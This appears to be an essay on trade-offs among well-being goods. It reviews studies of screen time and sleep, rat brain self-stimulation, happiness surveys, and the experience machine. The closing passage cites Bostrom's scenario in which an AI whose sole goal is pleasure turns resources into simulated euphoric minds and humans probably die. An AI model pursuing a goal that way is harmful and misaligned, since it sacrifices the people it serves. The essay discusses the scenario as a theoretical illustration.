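Cutting out the phone may not be the best way to recover the lost time. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) describes a German trial in which researchers asked some people to give up their phones for a week, others to use them for an hour less each day, and the rest to carry on as usual. Abstaining and cutting down both raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but the benefits of cutting down were stronger and lasted better over the next four months. We would expect this if the least valuable hour on the phone displaces something better, while other uses, such as arranging to meet a friend, are worth more than what they replace.

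### Sleep

Sleep is the largest block of time in most people's days, and it is easy to cut short because nobody else objects. Hjetland, Skogen and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of about 45,000 Norwegian students in *How and when screens are used*. Those who used screens in bed did so for an average of 42 minutes a night. Each additional hour of screen use in bed was associated with 24 minutes less sleep and 59 per cent higher odds of insomnia symptoms.

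More than half of the extra hour seems to come from time when students would not have been asleep. Some may go to bed earlier to watch something, and others would have lain awake anyway.

Students lost about the same amount of sleep per hour of use whether they used only social media, only other things such as films and audiobooks, or a mixture. Hjetland and colleagues argue that this supports displacement over arousal, because social media and an audiobook should not be equally exciting. But reverse causation would produce the same pattern. Students who can't sleep will fill the time with whatever they like, and those with worse insomnia will spend longer on it. The categories were also so broad that a single one could include both soothing and terrifying films.

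Students who used no screens in bed slept about as long as those who did (7.56 and 7.57 hours a night), which is also hard to explain if screens simply displace sleep. Hjetland and colleagues suggest that some poor sleepers avoid screens in the hope of sleeping better, which would hide a benefit of going without them.

Other studies help separate these explanations. Hjetland and colleagues cite research on young adolescents in which screen use lengthened the time between going to bed and trying to sleep, but not the time it then took to fall asleep, which points to lost time rather than arousal. They also cite a week-long study that tracked students' phones and found no harm to sleep from screen use in the two hours before the students fell asleep. Hökby and colleagues followed 4,810 Stockholm pupils aged 12 to 16 and found that those with more screen time at the start slept worse three months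 later. They tested which came first but do not claim to have proved causation.

A later bedtime shortens sleep only if the person has to get up at a fixed hour. In *Patterns of screen use and their association with sleep among medical students* (2026), students with more screen time went to bed later in every subgroup but slept less at night in only some. Heavier users also slept more during the day, so they may have made up some of the lost sleep.

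Castelo's phone-blocking trial gives a rough idea of how much sleep people regain when screen use falls. Participants reported sleeping 7.10 hours a night before the block and 7.39 hours at the end of it, a gain of about 17 minutes. Their phone use fell by more than two hours a day, so they spent roughly an eighth of the freed time asleep and most of the rest on waking activities.

### Chatbots

Chatbots could displace company more directly than television does, because they offer conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions for four weeks, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end of the trial, people who had used the chatbot more each day socialized less with other people, and were lonelier and more dependent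 on the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues assigned participants a type of chatbot but not an amount of use, and every group had a chatbot. People who were losing touch with their friends may therefore have chosen to use it more. The average participant used it for only about five minutes a day, too little to displace much time with friends. If heavy use reduces socializing, it may do so by making people less inclined to seek company. A trial that randomly assigned hours of use would be a better test of displacement.

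### Why heavy use is a poor model of maximizing pleasure

Many people who spend five hours a day on their phones do not seem to be trading sleep and time with friends for more pleasure. Half of American smartphone owners, and 80 per cent of those under 30, think they use their phones too much. Castelo and colleagues texted participants four times a week to ask how they felt at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 10. During the first two weeks, people whose phones were blocked from the internet averaged 6.62, and people without the block averaged 6.02. If those hours online had been the most pleasant available, blocking them should have lowered people's mood.

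Yet people find it hard to stop. All 467 participants had agreed to block the internet for two weeks, but only about a quarter kept to it. Goodman and colleagues estimate from users' responses to payment that the average user values Facebook at about $3.40 a day, or $1,240 a year, even though people who give it up become slightly happier. A desire theorist might count that value as evidence that Facebook is good for its users, though a hedonist would not. But participants in the 2018 experiment valued Facebook less after four weeks without it, so some of the earlier demand may have come from habit. People can want something strongly without enjoying it much, as later experiments on the brain show more clearly.

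Screen studies are therefore better evidence about competition for time than about the pursuit of pleasure. They show that an activity can take hours from sleep, village meetings and friends, as the fixed-resource model predicts for goods that a maximizer ignores. In the phone-blocking trial, however, mood, sleep and social connection all improved together, so the participants had not been on the frontier, where gaining more of one good means giving up some of another. Someone who was good at maximizing pleasure would have used the phone less for that reason alone.

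The woman in the time budget would likewise gain pleasure by spending that half-hour with her friends again. She would have reason to cut her time with them further only if screen time could give her more than six units of pleasure an hour.

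## Brain stimulation reward and the neglect of food, safety and other needs

Time on a phone can reduce sleep and time with friends because the hours in a day are limited. A person may also neglect a good she has time for because her motivation is focused on something else. The classic evidence comes from rats that could stimulate their own brains by pressing a pedal. They pressed it thousands of times an hour, in some experiments instead of eating.

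### The discovery

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported an effect that Olds and Milner had found by accident. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), the psychologist James Olds had gone to Montreal to study the brain, and a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes in rats. They were aiming for the midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery, and his first electrode ended up much too far forward. He switched on the current whenever the rat was in one corner of a table top, and the rat kept going back to that corner. When he changed the place, the rat's preference changed too.

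They then let rats deliver the current themselves. Olds (1958) describes the procedure in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Each press of a pedal gave the rat at most half a second of weak current through an electrode in its brain, and it had to let go and press again to get more. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal was under the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a well-placed electrode, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and the fastest reached 7,000.

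Some of Olds's colleagues suspected that each shock left something like an itch, which the next shock relieved. A maze experiment made this unlikely. Hungry rats ran to a pedal where they could stimulate their brains, and the time for their first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four, even though they had received no current since the day before and so had no fresh itch to relieve.

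### What rats gave up

To test how much pain rats would endure for brain stimulation, Olds let them press one pedal three times, then made them cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach another. Well-fed rats crossed for stimulation despite far more painful shocks than rats deprived of food for 24 hours would tolerate to eat. In 1958 Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as a day's hunger in some rats. He later reported in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that the difference in tolerated shock was fourfold.

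Animals will also put up with shocks for ordinary rewards. In *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, most of the male rats were still working for food on the fourth day of a test in which they were punished for doing so.

In *On the neural computation of utility*, the neuroscientist Peter Shizgal cites two experiments as showing that rats will work for stimulation of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and thirst, even when this means missing their only chance of the day to eat. One of them, Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965), studied food-deprived rats with electrodes in either the hypothalamus or the septal area, near the front of the brain. Shizgal also cites an experiment in which rats preferred stimulation to water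 after a long time without drinking.

Olds describes a similar experiment in which rats had 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When he added a pedal for brain stimulation, they almost stopped eating and would have starved to death if the experimenter had not stepped in.

### Whether the short session caused the starvation

If a rat needed 40 minutes to eat enough for a day, spending even ten minutes of a 45-minute session at the stimulation pedal would leave it short of food. If both pedals were available all day, it could spend 20 hours on stimulation and still have four left for eating. The same taste for stimulation might therefore starve a rat in a short session but do it little harm in a long one. If the rat wanted only stimulation, extra time wouldn't help, because it would spend that on stimulation too.

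In 1964, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats access to stimulation around the clock for weeks, with food always available, and the rats kept eating and sleeping. This is good evidence that the rats in the starvation experiments starved in large part because their sessions were short.

Olds's longer tests suggest that the electrode's position matters too. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or 24, which amounts to at most about eight minutes of current a day. Hypothalamic stimulation can evidently keep a rat pressing for more than a day at a stretch, even if the rat later settles into a livable routine.

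*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on rats whose medial forebrain bundle was stimulated continuously for up to six weeks. Stimulating this tract, which runs through the hypothalamus, produces some of the strongest reward effects. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilized within one to three weeks and then rose while the current was still on. The researchers say this refutes the old idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. The result does show that stimulation need not destroy appetite, but the rats received it without having to press anything, so they never had to choose between stimulation and food.

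Rats can also starve on short meals without an electrode. The psychologist Boakes describes a procedure, which Routtenberg helped to introduce in 1967, that gives rats a running wheel and only an hour a day to eat. Many run more and more and keep losing weight. The comparison with brain stimulation is loose because running burns energy as well as taking time, but a rat with one short meal a day has little margin for distraction.

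A rat that starves itself isn't maximizing its lifetime stimulation either. Suppose it has 45 minutes a day to divide between eating and stimulation, needs 40 of them to eat, and would die after ten days without food. If it never eats, it gets 450 minutes of stimulation before it dies. If it eats every day, it gets five minutes a day and reaches 450 minutes after 90 days, and laboratory rats can live for two years or more. The rats neglected food because they acted on what attracted them most at that moment.

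### What happens when the price changes

Economists can measure how two goods compete by changing their prices. Psychologists have done the same with rats by changing the number of lever presses required for each reward. Demand for a reward is inelastic if the rat works harder when more presses are required and so gets nearly as much as before, and elastic if it settles for much less.

Suppose a rat takes 100 pellets and 100 bursts of stimulation a day, and each pellet or burst requires ten presses. Now suppose the requirement doubles to 20 presses, and the rat takes 95 pellets but only 40 bursts. Its daily presses for food rise from 1,000 to 1,900, while its presses for stimulation fall from 1,000 to 800.

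According to Shizgal, Hursh and Natelson showed in 1981 that when rats can get food only in the test chamber, their demand for it is highly inelastic, meaning that their intake falls little as each reward takes more lever presses. Their demand for stimulation, which is also available only there, is highly elastic. Rats may ignore food when stimulation takes a single press, but they protect their food intake much better than their stimulation as the required presses increase. Most of the famous demonstrations required very little work for stimulation. It is therefore misleading to say that rats simply value stimulation more than food.

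Green and Rachlin (1991) measured how readily rats replace one reward with another. Food and water were poor substitutes for each other, but brain stimulation was a good substitute for both. It was about as interchangeable with food or water as with stimulation from a different lever.

Shizgal's explanation is that the brain works out what a reward is separately from how much it is worth. On his account, the electrode produces a signal of worth but no usable information about what the animal has received, so the rat cannot tell that stimulation isn't food. This makes stimulation an especially dangerous competitor to food, because the rat can choose it instead of eating but gets no nourishment from it.

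### A reward that does not wear off

Shizgal and Kent Conover (1994) made rats choose between a sugar solution and hypothalamic stimulation. When the stimulation was only moderately strong, rats chose sugar, even though they worked quite hard for the same stimulation when they couldn't get sugar. Above a certain strength, they chose stimulation every time. In another test, five of six rats preferred sugar and stimulation together to the same stimulation alone. The rats seemed to compare and add the two rewards on a common scale.

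When a large amount of sugar solution had built up in a rat's gut, the sugar lost most of its appeal and sometimes became unpleasant, but brain stimulation lost little or none of its appeal. Depleting rats of sodium made salty water far more attractive but did not change the appeal of stimulation. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the electrode acts after the stage where the body's needs adjust the value of a taste.

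Ordinary pleasures usually leave room for other goods because they wear off, so someone who wants pleasure soon turns to something else. The reward from hypothalamic stimulation does not wear off in this way, and hunger can make it more attractive. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that food deprivation often greatly increased self-stimulation at sites where the current also triggered eating. A rat that skips a meal may therefore want the stimulation more, even though it needs to eat.

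Recent stimulation can also shift what a rat wants. Shizgal describes two experiments in which thirsty rats chose between stimulation and water. They chose stimulation just after a free burst of it, but chose water without the burst, even though their thirst and the time available were the same. This is a clear case of captured motivation, but the effect seems short-lived, since the rats went back to water without another free burst.

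### Drugs, and company as an alternative

Drugs are the closest parallel to the electrode experiments. In 1985, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise let rats inject themselves with cocaine or heroin at any hour for 30 days. Ninety per cent of the cocaine group and 36 per cent of the heroin group died. The cocaine rats' health deteriorated badly, while the heroin rats maintained their weight and grooming. The harm here did not depend on a short session. But both drugs are poisonous in large doses, so we can't tell from the deaths how much of the harm came from neglecting food and rest.

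These rats lived alone with little else to do. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) gave rats that had learned to take methamphetamine or heroin a choice between the drug and time with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose company, even those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction. The preference weakened when company was delayed or came with a shock. So how strongly an animal prefers a drug depends on what else is available and how easily, much as the value of an hour on the phone depends on what it replaces. A person with friends close at hand can still choose them over a powerful reward, but someone who has let her friendships lapse no longer has that alternative.

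### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that liking and wanting usually occur together but can occur separately. Liking is the pleasure of having something. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull that makes an animal go after it, and it need not involve any conscious plan. A rat that presses a pedal 5,000 times an hour may therefore want the stimulation without enjoying it, though newspapers announced the discovery of a "pleasure area" in 1954.

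Researchers can get some evidence of liking from a rat's face, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Berridge and Valenstein used these reactions in 1991 to study hypothalamic stimulation that made rats eat more. The stimulation did not make the rats lick their lips more when they tasted sugar, which suggests that it did not increase eating by making food taste better.

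Shizgal describes similar evidence from a study of heroin addicts, who worked hard for low doses of morphine even though they rated both their liking for the doses and the amount they would pay for them at zero. They gave salt water similar ratings but did not work for it. At higher doses of morphine, their ratings matched their behaviour. Shizgal thinks that the brain can steer action without any feeling, but that strong signals usually reach awareness as pleasure if the animal is paying attention. On his view, intense stimulation may well be pleasant, but pressing a pedal doesn't prove it. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* raises the more sceptical possibility that activating these sites causes only craving.

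Even if the stimulation is pleasant, rats do not seem to choose by the total amount of pleasure. Once a burst has lasted long enough to reach its full effect, they are indifferent between it and a longer one of the same strength. Shizgal compares them to patients who remember a painful medical examination by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

Bodily needs motivate animals less than one might expect. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes rats that could press a bar to send food straight into their stomachs. In some studies the rats did not press at all, and in others they got only about 30 per cent of their normal calories this way. Hungry rats walked slowly towards a place where milk would go directly into the stomach, but ran to a place where they could taste it. So a rat at the stimulation pedal is weighing the current against the appeal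 of food, not against its survival, and an animal may have very little motivation to protect a good it badly needs.

### Newer experiments with light

An electrode activates every kind of cell near its tip, whereas optogenetics lets researchers activate only chosen cells by making them sensitive to light. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, light activated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever rats encountered a particular object. The rats came to pursue that object intensely, whether it was sugar, cocaine or a rod that gave them shocks. Only 7 of 29 rats worked reliably for the light alone, so the light seems to have made whatever accompanied it more attractive without being very rewarding itself. The rats' repeated return to a rod that hurt them is the best evidence here that wanting can separate from liking.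 It also shows that stimulation that captures an animal's motivation can make the animal less safe without giving it more pleasure.

However, the rats in *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* (2024) did work for amygdala stimulation alone, even licking an empty bottle to get it. The effect may depend on which cells the light reaches or how researchers test for it.

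Experiments with light have also reopened the question of how eating and reward are connected. The 1962 study concluded that the two effects could not be separated, because every rat that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate. But *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus* found no significant correlation between how much the light increased a rat's eating and how much the rat worked for the light. The correlations were 0.29 and 0.37 in about 25 rats, so a moderate link remains possible.

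### The few human cases

Surgeons implant electrodes in people only for serious illness, so there are few cases, and none of the patients was healthy to begin with. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review from the 1960s, mentions "extreme euphoria" at some sites and pain relief at others, but notes that patients' reports were not extensive. Olds wrote that self-stimulation left patients in a far better and happier condition, with less deterioration, than drug treatment ever had. Some had cancer and had previously relied on morphine. If stimulation relieved their pain, it may have made other goods easier to obtain, the opposite of what happened to the starving rats.

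The best-known case of neglect is a patient whom Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. Surgeons had put an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She discovered that stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she came to use the device all day. She neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it can happen to someone who knows what she is losing and has time to do other things.

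If the rats and this patient mainly craved the stimulation rather than enjoyed it, they are poor models of someone who maximizes pleasure. Such a person would give up anything she craved but didn't enjoy. Cravings are still a danger to her, though, because many intense pleasures also produce them. She needs her health for future pleasure, but she can look after it only if she can stop pursuing those pleasures for long enough.

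Suppose the woman in the sixteen-hour day, with c at 1/4, plans to spend six hours on her health, the amount that maximizes her pleasure, but finds the pleasure so compelling that she spends only one. She then gets 18.75 units of pleasure instead of 25. Her health is also worse, and she could regain some of both by stopping the pleasure sooner.

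## What the happiest people have less of, and what people give up for happiness

Surveys are closer to ordinary human happiness than experiments on rats with electrodes. Researchers can use them to check whether people who rate their lives at the very top of the scale have less of anything than those just below them.

If happiness and another good are jointly normal and positively correlated, the average level of the other good keeps rising with happiness. So if income or education falls among the happiest people, imperfect correlation alone can't explain it. Happiness may be lowering the other good, or whatever makes people so happy may leave them less time to pursue it. The fall could also come from the survey, if very few people chose the top answer or if some chose it carelessly.

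### The happiest people and their friends

In *Very Happy People* (2002), Ed Diener and Martin Seligman compared the happiest tenth of 222 students with average and unhappy ones. The happiest had stronger friendships and romantic relationships, and good relationships seemed to be necessary for great happiness, though not sufficient. *Happiest People Revisited* (2018) largely replicated this in a world sample. It also found that the happiest people were more likely than people of average happiness to live in happy societies with strong social support.

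Friendship therefore does not seem to decline among the happiest people. But comparing them with people of average happiness could miss a good that peaks somewhere between the two levels.

### Income and education at the top of the scale

Oishi, Diener and Lucas (2007), in *The Optimum Level of Well-Being*, looked for such peaks. Their largest source was the World Values Survey, with 118,519 people from 96 countries and regions. The table gives averages for men at four levels of life satisfaction. The pattern at the top is much the same for women.

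| Life satisfaction (1–10) | Income (1–10) | Education (1–10) | Political actions (0–5) | In a stable relationship | Kinds of volunteer work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.22 | 4.38 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.83 |
| 8 | 5.37 | 4.82 | 0.87 | 73% | 0.77 |
| 9 | 5.58 | 4.79 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 4.88 | 4.22 | 0.67 | 76% | 1.01 |

Income, education and political action are all lower at 10 than at 9, while relationships hold steady and volunteering rises. Oishi and colleagues had predicted most of this, though they expected volunteering to drop too. They think slight dissatisfaction pushes people to study, ask for better pay or sign a petition, but in a relationship it pushes them to look for someone else.

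This explanation doesn't work for education, because most adults finished school long before the survey and their present satisfaction can't have cut their schooling short. The volunteering figures are also odd, since men who rated their lives at 1 reported 0.96 kinds of volunteer work, more than any group except those who chose 10. Perhaps people who choose extreme answers also tick more boxes.

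### Who answers "ten"

Barrington-Leigh (2018), in *The econometrics of happiness*, offers the rival explanation that some people find a scale from 0 to 10 hard to use and simplify it to 0, 5 and 10. In a Canadian survey of about 93,000 adults, 26 per cent of those who had not finished high school rated their lives at 10, compared with 20 per cent of those with post-secondary education. The less educated group was also more than twice as likely to answer 5 and more than three times as likely to answer 0. A survey of 15-year-olds in 72 countries shows the same pattern among pupils who are weak at mathematics.

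This kind of rounding can create a false downturn. Suppose 100 people really are at ten and average 5 on an education scale, while another 60, who average 3, round up to ten from eight or nine. The people who report a ten then average 4.25. If those who report a nine average 4.8, education seems to fall at the top, even though the people who really are at ten have the most education.

Barrington-Leigh estimates that 14 per cent of the Canadians simplified the scale. Allowing for this raised the estimated effect of income on life satisfaction by 17 per cent and turned the effect of finishing high school from slightly negative to positive.

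Nobody seems to have applied this correction to the World Values Survey, so we don't know how much of the drop would remain. If rounding matters there, education should also dip at 5, near the middle of the scale. It dips for women but not for men. Women average 4.05 at 5, compared with 4.16 at 4 and 4.20 at 6.

### Other evidence for and against a downturn

Oishi and colleagues anticipated this kind of worry. In long-running German and British surveys, they averaged each person's life satisfaction over three or four years and compared it with later salary. Later salary was again lower among the most satisfied, including people who did not always give the top answer. But anyone whose four-year average is above 9 on a scale that ends at 10 must have answered 10 at least once, so the averages still include people who round up. Adjusting for early salary also flattened the curve by about a third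 in Germany and more than half in Britain, though the curve remained statistically significant in both.

A study of 193 Illinois students avoids the problem better, because it measured happiness from daily reports of emotion over about seven weeks. The happiest group had the most close friends and spent the most time dating. Its average grade was 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the next happiest group. Oishi and colleagues found that 3.8 was significantly below what a straight line would predict. This doesn't show that grades fall, because grades that level off would also be below a straight line. The happiest group had only 25 students, and the 0.3 gap in grades between the two groups is slightly less than twice its standard error, so chance could have produced it.

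Two studies measured happiness first and the outcome much later. In one, young Australians who were very satisfied at 18 had less schooling by 26 than those who were moderately satisfied. This is the best evidence that contentment itself holds people back. In the other, the American study mentioned earlier, college students who rated themselves in the top tenth for cheerfulness in 1976 earned $62,681 a year at about 37, while those who rated themselves above average earned $66,144. Among students from wealthy families, however, the most cheerful earned the most. Oishi and colleagues suggest that cheerful boldness helps people in a favorable environment, while contentment keeps people in a harsh one from improving their circumstances.

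They also cite a long study of gifted children. Those at the 75th percentile for cheerfulness were 21 per cent more likely to die at any given time than those at the 25th, and cheerful children grew up to drink, smoke and take risks more. This is a reason for concern about cheerfulness, but neither percentile is near the top, so the comparison doesn't isolate the most cheerful children.

One well-known claim about excessive positivity has been discredited. Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada calculated in 2005 that people function worse once their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by more than 11.6 to 1. Nicholas Brown, Alan Sokal and Harris Friedman showed in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (2013) that the equations behind this ratio had no valid connection to the data, and the journal withdrew the model.

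Achievement probably does fall slightly among very contented people, but by less than it appears to, partly because of how people answer surveys. Even taken at face value, the income figures show only a fall from a peak, since men who rate themselves 10 still earn more than men who rate themselves 5, although they have slightly less education.

### Whether happiness costs people meaning

Scott Alexander's essay on diverging tails treats positive emotion and a sense of meaning as correlated parts of happiness. In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey argues that the two are perfectly negatively correlated. He thinks the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal, so each gain in meaning brings an equal loss of positive emotion. His examples include a chief executive who is passionate about his company but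 finds the stress of it almost unbearable, and a war veteran who both hated and loved war.

Guzey then thought of counterexamples, people who find something deeply meaningful and also enjoy themselves. He concedes that nobody can survey every way of living, so we tend to pick examples that suit our story, which undermines his own claim as much as Alexander's.

A survey can't cover every way of living, but the researchers don't choose the lives one by one. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues questioned 397 American adults three times over a month for *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (2013). Happiness and meaning correlated at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, which rules out a perfect negative correlation among ordinary people.

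Readers may remember the study for the opposite message, because it also reports that people with more stress and worry had more meaningful but less happy lives. Those results hold one of the two goods constant, comparing people who are equally happy or who find equal meaning in their lives. We can use the published figures to calculate the simple correlation between meaning and each of the three hardships, without holding happiness constant, and it has the opposite sign.

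| | Correlation with happiness, meaning held constant | Correlation with meaning, happiness held constant | Simple correlation with meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | −0.47 | +0.18 | about −0.17 |
| Number of negative events | −0.38 | +0.18 | about −0.09 |
| Time spent worrying | −0.24 | +0.11 | about −0.06 |
| Share of time feeling good | +0.65 | +0.06 | about +0.51 |

So people under more stress found their lives slightly less meaningful. Stress goes with more meaning only among equally happy people, perhaps because someone who is as happy as others despite more stress is likely to have something that makes up for it. The last row, which bears most directly on Guzey's claim, shows that people who felt good more of the time also found more meaning in their lives.

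Part of Guzey's claim still holds. Parents who spent more time looking after their children found their lives more meaningful but no happier, and if anything slightly less happy. Baumeister and colleagues think people have children partly because they want meaning and will accept less happiness to get it. They call their results tentative because they computed many correlations and looked for those with opposite signs for happiness and meaning. A typical survey also includes few soldiers or company founders, so it provides little evidence about the extreme lives Guzey had in mind.

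Comparisons between countries can give different results from comparisons between people. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener's 2014 study of 132 countries, *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations*, reported that people in poorer countries had more meaning in life but less life satisfaction. Religion is more important in many poor countries and may supply meaning that income does not, which would produce a negative correlation between countries without anyone having to choose between the two goods.

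### What people choose when they can't have both

Correlations can't show whether anyone would knowingly accept less happiness to get something else. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people to make hypothetical decisions. One was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 and allows six. Respondents said which job they would choose and, in most versions, also which would make them happier.

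The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time, and most of the mismatches were in the same direction. The table gives results for Cornell University students, excluding those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Option A or option B | Expected A to make them happier but chose B | Expected B to make them happier but chose A |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
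| A sociable college or a selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included the fruit as a check, because only enjoyment should matter there, and people's choices and their predictions of happiness almost never disagreed. In all seven decisions that involved money, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain choices, although expected happiness was by far the best single predictor.

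The student who picks the practical career may be getting what she most wants, which a desire theory counts as good for her, though she expects to be less happy. If both are true and she is right about her happiness, satisfying her desire has lowered it, which is a trade-off between two welfare goods. But she may be making a mistake, or giving the answer that sounds responsible.

Real, high-stakes decisions are better evidence. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same team surveyed 561 American medical students just after they ranked the hospital training programmes they hoped to join. The matching system gives students good reason to rank programmes honestly, and they spend months deciding. A programme's prestige and how well it suited their partners counted for more in the students' rankings than in their predictions of happiness, and social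 life counted for less. Wrong predictions can't explain the gap, because the team compared the rankings with the happiness students predicted, not with how happy they later became.

People seem to favor happiness more when a survey lists it as an option. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to weigh happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred happiness to everything except health. They also cared more about feeling good than about being satisfied with their lives.

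Familiarity may account for some of these preferences. *Better the devil you know*, a study of 4,000 people choosing between happiness and physical health, found that unhappy people chose an unhappy life more often than others did, and that people in poor health were more willing to accept a life of poor health. If people lean towards the life they already know, their answers are a poor guide to the trade-off they would accept after living both ways.

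### Whether trying to be happy backfires

People who put happiness first may find that trying to be happy makes it harder. Iris Mauss and colleagues tested this in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (2011). They led some women to value happiness more, then showed them a happy or a sad film. These women enjoyed the happy film less than a comparison group did, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The groups showed no such difference with the sad film.

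Other experiments, however, suggest that trying to be happier can help. In *Trying to Be Happier Really Can Work* (2013), Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon had people listen to music. Those who tried to feel happier while upbeat music played ended up in a better mood than those who only listened. Ferguson and Sheldon gave people a task and music that suited it, whereas Mauss and colleagues instead made being happy seem more important, which gave people a standard to fall short of.

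The effect also seems to depend on how people pursue happiness. *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being* (Brett Ford and colleagues, 2015) reports that Americans who were more motivated to pursue happiness had lower well-being. In Germany there was no link, and in Russia and East Asia the more motivated people had higher well-being. Ford and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that people in more collectivist cultures pursue happiness through other people. If so, a woman who wants to be as happy as possible may do better to spend the evening with her friends than to keep checking how she feels, and her friendships would benefit too.

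## Maximizing pleasure, desire satisfaction and objective goods in turn, with ample resources

The people in these surveys had only ordinary ways of becoming happier, such as better company or more money. With enough resources and better technology, someone might no longer need friends or health to feel good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives this as a reason to expect theories of well-being to agree less in future than they do now. Hedonists and desire theorists both recommend good health today, although neither values it for its own sake. Once people have all the health and wealth they can use, the two theories will recommend very different lives. The life one theory recommends will fall behind by the other's standard, and "might even begin to get worse".

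### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) imagines a machine that gives people any experience they want. A woman floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether we should plug in for life. Someone maximizing her own pleasure should plug in if the machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life.

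Her achievements and friendships fall to zero because the novel and the friend do not exist. Nozick adds that someone in the tank is not courageous, kind or loving. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* quotes his remark that "there's no way he is". Most of her beliefs about her surroundings are false, and being deceived is on Parfit's sample list of things that are bad in themselves, so she may end up below zero on that item. Her health is partly protected, because she has to stay alive to feel anything but doesn't need to be able to walk.

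Whether the machine fulfils her desires depends on what they are about. According to Hauptli's (2013) *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, Nozick's first reason for refusing is that we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them. If the woman wants to write a novel, the machine leaves that desire unfulfilled, even though she will never find out. It would fulfil her desire completely if she wanted only to feel like a novelist.

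Nozick did not conclude that experiences are unimportant. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he wrote that we would also refuse to plug into an anesthetizing machine. Some of the reluctance to plug into the experience machine may also come from attachment to a familiar life, which seemed to affect people's choices between happiness and health too. A hedonist can therefore say that refusing is a mistake, but she can't deny that someone who plugs in loses their friendships.

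### Matter arranged only for pleasure

Keeping a whole human in a tank is a wasteful way to produce pleasure. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in 2012 for resources arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) suggests that an AI with pleasure as its only final goal might run simulated minds in states of euphoria and leave out every faculty that pleasure doesn't need, perhaps including memory, perception, language and the ability to plan. It might also have many minds share most of their machinery.

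We would expect this from the theorem about unmentioned attributes. Memory takes up computing power that could produce pleasure, so it is kept only if pleasure depends on it. Existing people take up resources too. Bostrom thinks we would probably all die, since simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

Ordinary pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that both are products of evolution and that the designers of a digital mind could leave them out. They also suspect that our best pleasures are much weaker than our worst pains. A few moments in a fire could deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal could add nearly as many, so natural selection would have favored making pain more intense than pleasure. If they are right, someone trying to maximize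 pleasure would gain far more by redesigning minds than by giving existing people better friends, food and music.

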